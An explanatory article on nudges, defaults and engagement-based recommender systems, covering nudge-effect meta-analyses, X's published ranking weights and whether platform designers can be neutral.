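# Influence loops in recommender systems and nudging products, and whether their designers can be neutral

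## Nudges, recommender systems and the claim to be neutral

Shops, apps and websites arrange the options they offer, and the arrangement affects what people choose. A supermarket manager decides which cereal stands at eye level, and a bank decides which box on its form is already ticked. Online, software now does much of this arranging, separately for each user, based on records of what that user did before. A dispute over neutrality recurs in the work of behavioural economists, computer scientists and philosophers of technology who have studied the practice. Companies that operate search engines and social media often describe their products as neutral, while many critics deny that they are or could be.

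### Choice architecture, nudges and defaults

Choice architecture is the way someone presents options: their order, wording, defaults and the effort each one takes. The person responsible is a choice architect. In *Choice Architecture*, Thaler, Sunstein and Balz (2012) apply the label to doctors who describe treatments to a patient, officials who decide where names go on a ballot, and parents who explain schooling options to a teenager. They add that most of these people do not realise they are choice architects.

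A nudge is a feature of choice architecture that predictably changes behaviour without removing options or significantly changing their cost. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein developed the idea with the economist Richard Thaler. In *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction* (2016), Sunstein counts reminders, warnings and GPS directions as nudges because anyone can ignore them at no charge. Taxes, fines and subsidies are not nudges because they change what an option costs. A nudge does not have to exploit a weakness of the mind. A GPS, for example, helps a perfectly rational driver who does not know the road.

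A default is what happens if a person does nothing. In the United Kingdom, since 2012, the government has required employers, in stages, to enrol eligible staff in a workplace pension automatically. Staff are eligible if they are aged between 22 and the state pension age and earn at least £10,000 a year, and those who do not want the pension have to opt out. According to the Institute for Fiscal Studies (2026), in *Automatic enrolment*, the share of eligible private-sector employees with a workplace pension rose from just over 40% in 2012 to 89% in 2024. Opting out has become more common but is still fairly rare, with the latest rate at about 11 to 12%, according to Pensions Age (2026), in *AE-eligible workplace pension participation reaches 90%*.

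The default cannot account for all of that rise. Employers must also pay in at least 3% of an enrolled employee's qualifying earnings (the slice of pay between £6,240 and £50,270), so anyone who opts out gives up the employer's money. By Sunstein's test, automatic enrolment is a nudge and the employer's contribution is an incentive, and the participation figures reflect both.

### Recommender systems and feeds

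A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user by predicting how that user will respond. The items may be videos, products, songs, news stories or friends' posts. European lawmakers defined the term more broadly in the Digital Services Act (2022), the EU's main law on online platforms, to include any fully or partly automated system that a platform uses to suggest information or to determine its "relative order or prominence". There is no mention of predictions about the user in this definition, so even a list that software sorts by date would seem to count.

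Most of the predictions concern engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, comments, watch time and return visits. In *What is algorithmic amplification and why should we care?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan writes that social media feeds are produced by software "predicting what we're most likely to engage with". Companies' interest in engagement is largely commercial. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Edelson and co-authors explain that companies tune their feeds for session length, engagement and daily return visits because these represent attention they can sell to advertisers. They conclude that such feeds are optimised to be good "for advertisers first and users second". They also note that, depending on its business, one company may care more about keeping people on the platform for longer, and another about getting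 them to click more links.

In an algorithmic feed, a recommender system selects and orders the posts. This is usually compared with a chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. A chronological feed involves no guess about what the reader will enjoy, but its order still favours whoever posted last.

### Once round the influence loop

Unlike a pension default, a recommender system uses people's choices to shape its later recommendations. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the technical literature, describes a cycle with three stages. Users' behaviour produces data. A model, the part of the software that makes predictions, is fitted to those data. The model's recommendations go back to the users, whose next actions produce more data.

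Suppose a woman opens a video app one evening and sees ten videos, one about sailing. She skips the other nine and watches the sailing video to the end. The app records this, and the next update raises the model's estimate of how likely she is to watch sailing videos. The following evening, three of the ten videos are about sailing, and she watches two of them. By the end of the month, half the videos she sees are about sailing. This is the influence loop, in which the system's output changes behaviour and the changed behaviour shapes the next output.

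The system's estimate of the user's interests may have changed along the way, or the user herself may have. She might have loved boats since childhood, in which case a month of viewing corrected a poor guess by an app that had no record of this. Or she might have had no interest in boats until the videos kept coming, and now she is looking at dinghy prices. A change in what a person wants, as distinct from the system's estimate of it, is a preference shift. She might also be watching sailing videos because the app puts them in front of her.

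The app's records look much the same in all these cases. Chen and colleagues stress that behaviour data are observational rather than experimental: people can respond only to the items the system has shown them, so the data reflect the system's earlier choices. They also write that users and recommender are in "a process of mutual dynamic evolution" in which recommendations update people's interests as well as their behaviour. This describes how the cycle can work, but experiments are needed to find out how often it changes anyone's interests, and by how much.

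The British pension scheme also has a kind of loop, but it is slow and public. The minimum total contribution is 8% of qualifying earnings, and it will stay at that level until the government changes it, however savers behave. A commission is studying the question and expects to publish its proposals in early 2027. A feed makes the equivalent adjustment automatically, and differently for each user. People at the company decide what the software records and predicts, but nobody there decides to show this particular woman more boats.

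### What counts as a value

In this debate, "value" means anything a person can endorse or promote, noble or not, so pleasure and profit are values, as is autonomy. A design favours a value when it makes outcomes that serve that value more likely than some other workable design would.

The pension default favours income in old age over spending money now. The Institute for Fiscal Studies modelled a rise in the minimum contribution to 12% of earnings between £6,240 and £65,000, assuming that employers would recover their share through lower wages. Take-home pay would fall by about 1.2% for the lowest-earning third of employees and about 0.6% for the highest-earning third. Anyone who supports the higher rate has to believe that the later income is worth the present loss, including for people who have little to spare.

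In that case the government has said openly what the policy is for, but often nobody has stated a design's purpose. Thaler and his co-authors mention magazine subscriptions that renew automatically, so many people go on paying for magazines they do not read. A publisher might have introduced automatic renewal only to save its readers from filling in a form, but the design would still favour the publisher's revenue. Similarly, the philosopher Milo Phillips-Brown (2023) notes in *Algorithmic neutrality* that the choice of what an algorithm is for can favour one group, ideology or way of life above another, "even without any intent to do so".

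### What the executives said

Phillips-Brown opens that paper with statements from the heads of three large technology companies, who each present neutrality as an ideal. The statements differ more than they seem to when read together.

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, appeared before the Judiciary Committee of the US House of Representatives on 11 December 2018. Conservative members accused Google of tilting its products to the left, though Axios reported in *Google CEO refutes conservative claims of search bias* (2018) that no hard evidence had supported the charge. Pichai replied, "We build our products in a neutral way," as quoted by the news agency AFP in *Google CEO spars with lawmakers on bias, privacy* (2018). When pressed on search results, he said that Google starts from the keyword and returns "what we are able to assess as the most relevant information".

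When Mark Zuckerberg wrote "My goal is to be neutral", he was explaining why he would stay out of an election as a donor, not describing how Facebook orders posts. The sentence comes from a letter on Meta's letterhead (2024) to the same committee, dated 26 August. Its paragraph begins "Apart from content moderation" and discusses money he gave to local election offices in 2020. Some people believed that the money had helped one party, so he would not give again. Phillips-Brown takes the sentence to cover both political donations and content moderation. An earlier paragraph of the letter is more informative about how Facebook orders posts. In it, Zuckerberg recalls that in autumn 2020 the company temporarily demoted a *New York Post* story about Joe Biden's family while it waited for fact-checkers, and says that it should not have done so.

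Elon Musk posted his statement in April 2022, shortly after he announced that he would buy Twitter, as Scroll.in reported. "For Twitter to deserve public trust, it must be politically neutral," he wrote, adding that this "effectively means upsetting the far right and the far left equally". Musk's test is about how people react to what a company builds, whereas Pichai had spoken of how his company builds it. A platform could pass one test and fail the other, for instance if its staff applied a rule against threats with complete fairness but one political camp made more threats.

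### Three claims under one word

Defenders of these products use "neutral" for at least three separate claims, and an argument against one of them may leave the others untouched.

The most modest claim is that the company has no agenda. Pichai told the committee in his written testimony (2018) that he leads Google "without political bias", and Zuckerberg's remark about elections is a claim of the same kind. Because this is a claim about motives, investigators can test it by reading internal documents and ranking rules and by questioning staff. Even a sceptic about neutrality can accept it. Sunstein holds that no one can avoid choice architecture, since every website has some design, but he thinks that choice architects can aspire to "important kinds of neutrality", among religions, between men and women and across political views. However, the claim covers only the values it names. A ranking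 free of party politics can still be shaped by profit, and Pichai himself gave profit as a reason for even-handedness when he testified that political bias would go against Google's "core principles and our business interests".

A bolder claim is that the company only gives people what they want. Phillips-Brown quotes a Facebook product director named Cathcart, who said in 2016 that the company wanted its News Feed to show "what you're most interested in" and had no interest in "adding our point of view". On this account, the values in the ranking are the user's own. The position has moral force because the obvious alternative is a company that overrules its users for their own good. Its weak point is that the company knows what people want mostly through revealed preference, which it infers from behaviour. This can differ from stated preference, which is what people say they want when asked.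 The claim also works best if the wants existed before the product did. If the app gave the woman in the example her taste for boats, the company can truthfully say in June that it is showing her what she wants, but nobody could tell from that statement whether the app helped create the want.

The third claim concerns technology in general. What philosophers call the neutrality thesis holds that technological artefacts do not and cannot embody moral values, and that only their uses can be good or bad. Whether a kitchen knife cuts bread or injures someone, the credit or blame goes to the person holding it. The thesis does not depend on anyone's honesty, since a knife-maker with terrible motives can still make an ordinary knife. Pichai expressed a similar view in his testimony when he called himself a technology optimist because he believes in people "and their ability to use technology to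 improve their lives", though trusting users falls short of the full thesis. The thesis also fits a feed less well than a knife, because it is hard to say who is using a feed when the reader scrolls and the company operates the ranking at the same time.

The force of the objections also depends on which kind of neutrality a company claims. Phillips-Brown argues that an aim such as relevance cannot settle every ranking, so some rankings must depend on a further value. This is a problem for a company that claims to rank purely by what its users want, but much less so for one that claims only to have kept party politics out, a narrower neutrality that Phillips-Brown agrees is possible.

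## How defaults, order and effort change behaviour

The claim that a company only gives people what they want is easier to defend if presentation has little effect on what they choose. Psychologists and economists have run hundreds of experiments on this effect. They broadly agree about how presentation influences choices, but still disagree, sometimes sharply, about how large the influence is.

### How presentation acts on a person

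Defaults work partly through inertia, because changing a setting takes attention and a little effort, and people put it off. A default can also come across as advice if people assume that whoever chose it had a good reason. Autoplay relies mostly on inertia. It starts the next episode unless the viewer stops it, so a viewer who does nothing keeps watching instead of stopping when the episode ends.

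Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, describe Johnson and Goldstein's well-known comparison of organ donation laws. In European countries that register people as donors unless they object, registration was nearly 60 percentage points higher than in countries where people have to sign up. Someone who has never thought about organ donation counts as a donor under the first kind of law but not the second, and the countries may also differ in other ways, so the gap does not mean that the default persuaded 60 people in every hundred.

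Position matters because people tend to read a list from the top and stop when they find something good enough. Feeds, search results and shop pages all depend on this, but the effect of position is hard to separate from other influences. In one online experiment, researchers moved the two vegetarian dishes on a restaurant menu into their own section, and fewer people chose them. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022) point out in *Meaningless Means #1* that the move also put both dishes last, whereas one had come first on the ordinary menu. The researchers later varied the order and still found a significant effect in the same direction, so the separate section probably did put people off.

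Designers can also remove or add effort. Infinite scroll loads more posts as the reader nears the bottom of the screen, so the reader never reaches the end of a page, where they would have to decide whether to go on. Outside software, *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* cites an earlier synthesis on healthy eating, in which making healthy food easier to reach had a larger effect than nutrition labels or attractive pictures. "Sludge" is effort that a designer adds or leaves in place. A customer might join a service with one click, but have to search three menus and turn down two special offers to leave. By Sunstein's test, a long enough cancellation process is no longer a nudge, because it significantly increases the effort an option takes.

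Deceptive design, also known as dark patterns, is the use of interfaces that get people to do something by misleading or obstructing them. A shop might show a countdown that restarts whenever the page reloads, print the "no thanks" link in pale grey, or add insurance to an order with a box that is already ticked. These tricks use the same techniques as ordinary nudges, but many of them work only on people who have not noticed them. A fake countdown does nothing to a shopper who knows it is fake. Making cancellation difficult can work even on customers who see what the company is doing, because they may still give up. The EU's Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate their users.

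Social counts, such as likes, views and "12 people are looking at this room", show people what others are doing, which is most useful when they are unsure. The best-known field evidence comes from household energy use. Mertens and colleagues report that in an experiment with more than 600,000 US homes, households that regularly received letters comparing them with similar neighbours cut their energy use by an average of 2%. The letters showed what neighbours had done independently, whereas a like count depends partly on the software, because a post it ranks highly reaches more people and so has more chances to be liked.

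Prompts such as notifications draw users' attention to an app, though they may not make it any more appealing. Streaks give users something to lose. The app counts consecutive days of use and resets the count to zero after a missed day, so a language learner on day 200 has a reason to open the app that is unrelated to learning the language.

Most screens combine several of these features, and their effects do not simply add up. In *Digital Nudge Effects in Optimal Stopping Games* (2026), people opened boxes one at a time and chose when to stop. A counter showing a number of boxes led them to open significantly more, and its effect outweighed that of a weaker default. The same counter produced the worst result when combined with a cue about what other players did. The researchers call for larger samples to confirm this.

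### How large the effects are

Researchers usually measure these effects with Cohen's *d*, the difference between the average results with and without the nudge, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much people vary). If the results follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.43 means that about two-thirds of the nudged people score above the average of the others, compared with half when *d* is 0.

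The disputed figure comes from Mertens and colleagues, who combined more than 200 studies of nudges towards behaviour that the researchers considered personally or socially desirable, with about 2.1 million participants. They first reported an average effect size (*d*) of 0.45, which a correction lowered to 0.43. In the first version, they reported an average of 0.62 for defaults and expected about 15% of nudges to backfire.

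They also found signs of publication bias, the tendency for successful studies to be published more often than failures. Small studies in their sample tended to report larger effects, as one would expect if small studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. They calculated that severe publication bias could bring their original average down to 0.03, but they thought the data only partly supported assuming bias that severe.

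Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) thought the publication bias was severe. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, they reanalysed the data with a method that combines several models of how results go missing and gives more weight to those that best predict the data. They ran it once on all the results and once on only the most precise result from each study. The table gives their average *d* for each kind of nudge.

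| Kind of nudge | Uncorrected | Corrected, all results | Corrected, most precise results |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Information, such as labels | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Structure, such as defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

For nudges overall, the analysis of all results barely favoured either an effect or no effect, and the analysis of the most precise results favoured a real effect by about three to one. The title of their paper is easy to misread as saying that nudges do nothing. The evidence against an effect was much stronger for information nudges. Structure nudges matter most for apps and feeds, and their effect is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 0.00 to 0.43 in the analysis of all results.

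Several researchers object to the single average, whether corrected or not. Simmons and colleagues looked up the most extreme studies in the data. The largest effect on food choice, a *d* of 3.08, came from a study of a cafeteria where customers ate more pasta on days when it served bigger portions. Barbara Rolls, who co-wrote that study, told them that it had involved no nudging. Simmons and colleagues also doubt that every nudge in personal finance has an effect of exactly zero, as the corrected figures imply, because the category includes defaults for car insurance.

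Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) raises a more technical objection. About 91% of the published results are positive, so a model that assumes true effects are spread symmetrically around zero implies that a great many negative results were never published. They may exist, but the data would also fit if most nudges do very little, a few do a lot and hardly any backfire. The blog estimates an average effect of 0.37, with a range from 0.14 to 0.60, using only the positive results and correcting for selection among them. This helps to show that some nudges work, but it is of little use for predicting the effect of an untested one because it leaves out the failures.

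Another reanalysis of the same data, *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* (2026), puts the average in between, at 0.17, with too much uncertainty to rule out zero. It also estimates that null and negative results were published at about a twelfth of the rate of significant positive ones.

One way to avoid the problem is to study a complete set of trials, including the failures. For *RCTs to Scale* (2022), DellaVigna and Linos obtained every trial run by two of the largest "nudge units" in the United States, teams that test nudges for government agencies. They compared these 126 randomised trials, covering 23 million people, with trials in academic journals. In the journals, the average nudge raised the share of people who took the desired action by 8.7 percentage points, or about a third. In the nudge units' trials, the average rise was 1.4 points, or 8%.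 DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges themselves. The 1.4-point figure is probably the best guide to what an ordinary government nudge achieves, though it may not apply to an app. *Scaling Nudges* (2025) examines two other reasons why effects can shrink in wider use: people's initial motivation, and substitution, where a person does more of one thing and less of another.

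More recent syntheses also found small average effects. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) pooled 269 meta-analyses covering 6,327 randomised trials of nudges and other interventions, including financial incentives and training. The average effect fell from 0.17 to 0.06 after correction. *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 144 estimates from 91 field studies and found a corrected average effect of zero. For the 11 nudge estimates, the average fell from 0.35 to 0.17, with a range that still reached zero. When the researchers left out models that treat large effects in small studies as a warning sign, the overall data no longer favoured either an effect or no effect.

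### How a test becomes a loop

An A/B test is a randomised trial that a company runs on its own users. Suppose a video service shows a ten-second countdown before autoplaying the next episode, and someone on the product team wonders whether five seconds would be better.

The software randomly assigns a million viewers to each version. After a week, 60.0% of viewers with the long countdown have gone on to another episode, against 60.3% of those with the short one. With groups this large, chance would very rarely produce such a gap, so the team gives everyone the short countdown. The next test starts from this design and might compare five seconds with no countdown at all. This is an influence loop, even though every viewer sees the same screen, because what viewers did under one design has determined the next.

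Few academic researchers can work at this scale. Hardaker and colleagues calculate that a study would need at least 40,100 observations to detect an effect of 0.028 reliably. A popular app might collect that many in a morning, but fewer than half of the estimates in the paper's large-sample group were based on that many.

The next step is to give different viewers different versions. The records may show that the short countdown works best late at night, or on people who have just started a series. The software can then choose the version it predicts will keep each viewer watching, while still assigning a small share of viewers at random so that it keeps learning. Nobody has to wait for a test to finish or decide what to do about the result.

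In *'Hypernudge'*, the legal scholar Karen Yeung (2017) named this kind of choice architecture, which is personal, continuously updated and tested on the people it steers. A hypernudge is better understood as a changing system of nudges than as a new type of nudge. A road sign gives every driver the same advice, whereas a navigation app suggests a route to one driver, revises it when she takes a different turning, and uses her speed to advise the drivers behind her. Yeung describes techniques that find correlations nobody would otherwise notice and use them to steer people "in directions preferred by the 'choice architect'". Drivers usually share the goals of a navigation app's designers, but viewers may not share those of a video service's designers.

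The loop between testing a nudge and using it is much weaker in government than in product teams. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2022) followed up 73 trials in US city departments and found that the departments used the nudge in later communications after only 27% of the trials. A product team can often release the winning version to everyone with a software update.

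An A/B test also measures only the outcome that the team has chosen. *Designing Adaptive Digital Nudging Systems with LLM-Driven Reasoning* (2026), which concerns nudging software built on language models, lists effectiveness and user impact as separate qualities of a nudge. Effectiveness is whether people do what the designer intended, while user impact is the effect on their own goals, preferences or well-being. The countdown test measured effectiveness. To learn about user impact, the service would have to ask viewers the next morning whether they were glad they had stayed up.

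### Whether small effects are harmless

Even if the average nudge does almost nothing, particular nudges such as autoplay and notifications may still have large effects. The weak average is some evidence against describing apps as mind control, and companies could add that users can switch these features off. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* takes weak average effects seriously, but also stresses how uncertain it still is which nudges are highly effective.

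The most familiar reply is that small effects can add up across a population, as Kaiser and colleagues note. A feature that changes the behaviour of 1.4% of 100 million users affects 1.4 million people. However, the effect on each person is still small, and it is not obviously harmful for 1.4 million people to watch one more episode of something they enjoy. Scale matters most when a rare outcome is serious, or when the small change affects a collective decision, such as an election.

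Small changes to a product can add up to a larger effect on one person. If a viewer has a 60% chance of continuing after every episode, she will watch an average of 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5 more episodes per session. Ten successful tests that each add 0.3 percentage points would raise the chance to 63% and the average to 0.63 ÷ 0.37, or about 1.7. That is an increase of about 14%, from changes that no viewer would have noticed. This calculation assumes that the gains add up and that she never gets tired, so it is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. The effects of repeated influence can also continue after the influence stops. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review of research on self-regulation, reports that the effect of home energy reports fades by only 10 to 20% a year after the letters stop, as one would expect if some households had formed a habit.

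Testing and targeting also matter because a company does not have to use the average nudge. Replication Index found that the model used by Maier and colleagues implies a standard deviation of about 0.3 in the true effects of nudges. If a company drew ten nudges at random from a bell curve with that spread, centred on zero, and could measure each one exactly, the best would have an expected effect of about 0.46. That is slightly more than the uncorrected average that started the dispute. Ten versions of one button will differ much less than ten studies of pasta, pensions and bedtimes, so the real gain from choosing the best version should be smaller. Still, a product can be full of nudges that work even if the average effect is near zero, because the company has discarded the others.

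The published trials may also be a poor guide to products because many of them try to get people to exercise, save or take medicine, which can mean acting against a habit day after day. *Emotion Beyond Bias* reports larger average effects for food and environmental choices, which people often make once, than for health behaviour that they have to keep up, although the differences were not statistically reliable. Autoplay requires no such effort, because the app repeats the nudge after every episode and the viewer only has to do nothing. It may therefore work better than the average public-health nudge, but only trials of autoplay could settle that.

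The off switch partly solves the problem of repetition. If the setting is easy to find, a viewer can turn autoplay off once instead of having to stop each new episode, as long as the company does not turn it back on in the next update.

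## How engagement becomes a ranking score

A feed has to choose among thousands of posts in the moment after someone opens the app, whereas a product team testing a countdown has a week to compare two designs. The feed's software chooses by giving each post a ranking score, a single number that determines its place in the order.

On social media, the score comes mostly from engagement. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, Narayanan explains that a company may care about advertising revenue, user satisfaction or even civic goals, but none of these helps software decide which post to show one person at one moment. Nobody has a good way to trace a user's long-term satisfaction back to a single post. Engagement gives the software feedback on every post, even when the user just scrolls past.

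### From thousands of posts to one list

The social network X, formerly Twitter, is a convenient example because it has published much of the code behind its "For you" feed. When a user opens the feed, the software first gathers candidate posts. Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, an article for a Russian security news site, that one component fetches recent posts from accounts the user follows, while others search the rest of the network. Together they produce a few thousand posts, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the code. The search can be crude because the software only has to find plausible posts at this stage, not rank them.

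A model then estimates how likely the user is to take various actions on each post, such as liking it, replying, copying its link, muting its author or reporting it. The blogger counts about sixty predictions per post, including how many seconds the user will spend looking at it. The model learns from past behaviour, which Narayanan sums up as how similar users engaged with similar posts. Most of the probabilities are small. On most platforms people engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts, and even on TikTok with only a little over 5%.

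The software combines these predictions into one score and then adjusts it. On X, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%, with a floor of 25%, so that one prolific account cannot fill the feed. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75% of their score. The software may also lift one little-seen post by a small account to around fifteenth place to see how people respond to it.

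Before scoring posts, the software discards duplicates and posts from blocked accounts. After scoring, it checks the top 50 for labels such as spam or graphic violence, more strictly when the user does not follow the author. It displays 35 and keeps the other 15 as spares in case some fail the check. It may then reorder the posts so that advertisements do not appear next to unsuitable ones.

### The weighted sum

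The usual way to combine the predictions is to multiply each probability by a weight and add up the results:

score = sum over all actions of (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

Suppose a feed predicts only likes and comments. Post A has a 0.10 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a comment. Post B has a 0.04 chance of a like and a 0.03 chance of a comment. If both weights are 1, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.07, so A ranks first. If the comment weight rises to 15, A scores 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25 and B scores 0.04 + 0.45 = 0.49, so B ranks first.

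A ranks first if a comment counts for less than three likes, and B ranks first if it counts for more, although the posts, the user and the predictions are the same. Giving comments and likes equal weight is also a choice, because it treats a comment, which someone has to write, as worth the same as a like. A company that left comments out of the score would be giving them a weight of zero.

Only the ratios between the weights matter for the order. Doubling all of them doubles every score and leaves each post where it was.

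### The weights that companies have used

Facebook's early ranking formula, EdgeRank, used no machine learning. Around 2010 it ranked an item by the user's closeness to the poster, the item's type and its age. Engineers decided by hand how much each type should count, for example giving photos more weight than text. Machine learning later replaced EdgeRank. In 2018 Facebook introduced a score called "meaningful social interactions". Narayanan pieced together its formula from the company's public descriptions and from documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former employee. A model predicted the probability of each kind of interaction, such as a like or a comment, and staff set a weight for each kind. The formula then adjusted the weighted total for the user's closeness to the poster.

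That last adjustment is odd if the aim is engagement, because a good model should already have learned whose posts a user responds to. Narayanan interprets it as an attempt to favour friends and family, accepting some loss of short-term engagement in the hope of satisfying people more in the long run. By 2019 the company had found that the change was also helping divisive posts, the opposite of what it had intended.

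In March 2023, Twitter became the first major platform to publish its formula, as Narayanan noted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*. The company kept the weights separate from the code because staff changed them so often, and it had already updated the published file once by the time Narayanan wrote. Hello AI's *X Just Open Sourced Its Algorithm* lists weights of about −369 for a predicted report and +75 for a predicted reply that the post's author would engage with.

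heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* reported that the code X released in January 2026 still calculated a weighted sum of predictions. The newsletter Machine Learning At Scale found 22 weighted actions in the May version and described the sum as tuned by engineers. The hand-set weights had seemed for a while to be gone, because the documentation for the new code said, "We have eliminated every single hand-engineered feature." That claim is about the model's inputs and doesn't cover the weights applied to its outputs.

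On 13 August 2026 X published the numbers as well. The table gives the main weights that Antipov lists.

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 |
| Replying, quoting or sending in a direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Opening the post | 0.4 |
| Following a link to another site | 0.2 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
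| Tapping "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

With these weights, and counting a comment as a reply, post A scores 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 and post B scores 0.02 + 0.15 = 0.17. If the model also predicted a 0.0003 chance of a report for B, B's score would fall by 0.07, making it equal to A's.

Each weight multiplies the probability that this viewer will take an action, such as liking or reporting the post, not the number of likes or reports the post has received. People soon overlooked this, divided the report weight of 234 by the like weight of 0.5, and announced that one report cancels 468 likes. The trade site Social Media Today made a similar mistake by describing the weights as points "per action". X's developers added an explanation to the code the next day. The average probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that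 of a like, so on an average post the report term subtracts less than half of what the like term adds.

This makes it hard to infer X's priorities from the weights, because each weight partly compensates for how rare an action is. If a user has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.5% chance of replying, both terms add 0.025, even though the reply weight is ten times larger. X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, confirmed that the algorithm had at one time favoured replies but said, "This is no longer true," as quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*. To tell whether a feed favours replies, an outsider would need to know how much the predicted chance of a reply varies from post to post, as well as the weights.

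X's published weights include a bonus for people who follow each other, which raises the reply weight on their original posts from 5 to 20. These people presumably reply to each other more often than to strangers, so rarity can't be the reason for the bonus. Someone at X apparently wanted more conversations between mutual followers.

X's staff still appear to be adjusting the weights. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* (December 2026), an X user named Mick traced the weight on "not interested" from −43.2 in August to −47.52, −52.272, −53.07 and finally −55.72. This is one person's reading of the code, made with the help of an AI model. The first two steps are increases in size of exactly 10%, which looks more like a person adjusting the weight than a model learning it. Over the same months the like weight rose from 0.5 to 0.708, so "not interested" became slightly weaker relative to a like, going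 from about 86 times its weight to about 79.

### What a click leaves out

Even a perfect prediction of what somebody will do may be a poor guide to what they want. Clicks partly reflect where an item appeared in the list and whether the user saw it at all. Chen and colleagues add that people's ratings and likes tend to drift towards those of the crowd. Engineers have methods for correcting these distortions, at least in part.

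Some behaviour is harder to interpret because it records attention accurately but is weak evidence of approval. YouTube ranked videos by their chance of a click until 2012, when misleading and sexualised thumbnails had become so common that it switched to expected watch time. Watch time has a similar weakness, because people watch things they would never recommend. In 2023 Narayanan praised Twitter for apparently leaving out predictions of how long a user would pause over a post, arguing that ranking by such pauses rewards "trashy content that people can't help rubbernecking". By August 2026 X's formula added 0.004 to a post's score for each predicted second of viewing, so 125 seconds added as much as a like predicted with certainty.

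### Two selves and one session

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the fullest account of how engagement and benefit can diverge, using a mathematical model. In its opening example, a guest at a party finishes a bowl of crisps almost without noticing, and the host takes this as a sign of enjoyment and refills it. The guest may have been hoping that the host would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, the guest would probably have welcomed a refill.

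The model treats each user as having two selves, one reflective and one impulsive. The reflective self wants a certain amount of content and then something else to do. The impulsive self reacts faster, and only to the item on the screen. If that item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next one before the reflective self can decide whether to leave. But the reflective self decides whether to open the app, knowing what the impulsive self is like.

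Four quantities determine what happens. The average value of an item to the reflective self is *v*, and *W* is what the user could have gained by spending the same time elsewhere. After each item there is a probability *q* that the reflective self still wants more. The probability that an item hooks the impulsive self is *p*, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness. If the user opens the app at all, then on average:

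session length = 1 ÷ (1 − *q*) + *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

net benefit = (*v* − *W*) ÷ (1 − *q*) − *pW* ÷ (1 − *p*)

The first half of each formula covers the part of the session that the reflective self wants. The second half covers the rest of the session, when the user gets nothing from the items and still loses *W* on each one.

In one example, an item is worth 1.6 to a user, the alternative is worth 1, and *q* is 0.8. She wants five items on average and gains 0.6 from each, for a net benefit of 3. The company then makes its items more moreish and changes nothing else.

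| Chance that an item hooks her (*p*) | Average items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 1/2 | 6 | 2 |
| 2/3 | 7 | 1 |
| 3/4 | 8 | 0 |
| 4/5 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

The company sees engagement rise with each increase in moreishness until the user quits altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the setting that maximises engagement always leaves the user with a benefit of exactly zero. They suggest that this is why some of a platform's heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

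Sessions can also lengthen for good reasons. If the company raised *q* from 4/5 to 5/6 by keeping its posts interesting for longer, without making them moreish, the same user would average six items and gain 3.6. Moreish posts may also be more enjoyable. Suppose that *v* rises by 0.8 times *p*. At *p* = 1/2 she again averages six items, and her benefit peaks at 4. If the company keeps raising *p*, her sessions grow to about eleven and a half items while her benefit falls to zero.

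A company that looked only at session length would see six items whether the user's benefit was 2, 3.6 or 4. Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately leave profit out of the model and have the company try to help its users, to show that a well-meaning platform can go wrong simply by assuming that what people do is what they want. A charity that built a browser tool to reorder people's feeds from their clicks could go wrong in the same way.

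Some of the model's limits favour the platforms. The reflective self correctly predicts how each visit will go and avoids the bad ones, so nobody in the model is worse off on average for having the app. Real users may predict badly, in which case the harm could be greater. The model also leaves out the influence loop, because it treats every item as a random draw from the same pool. Finally, it assumes that the reflective self's wants are the person's real ones, but someone who spends an evening watching comedy clips and regrets it the next morning may have been right to watch them.

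### What young adults said and did

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) studied the same conflict in real people in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*. They recruited active US social media users through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and showed them a mock feed to measure their revealed preferences. The researchers judged the quality of posts by NewsGuard's reliability ratings for the sources. Participants said they wanted high-quality information but often engaged with low-quality posts. In interviews, they attributed the mismatch to feeds that prioritise engagement, while they themselves prioritised quality.

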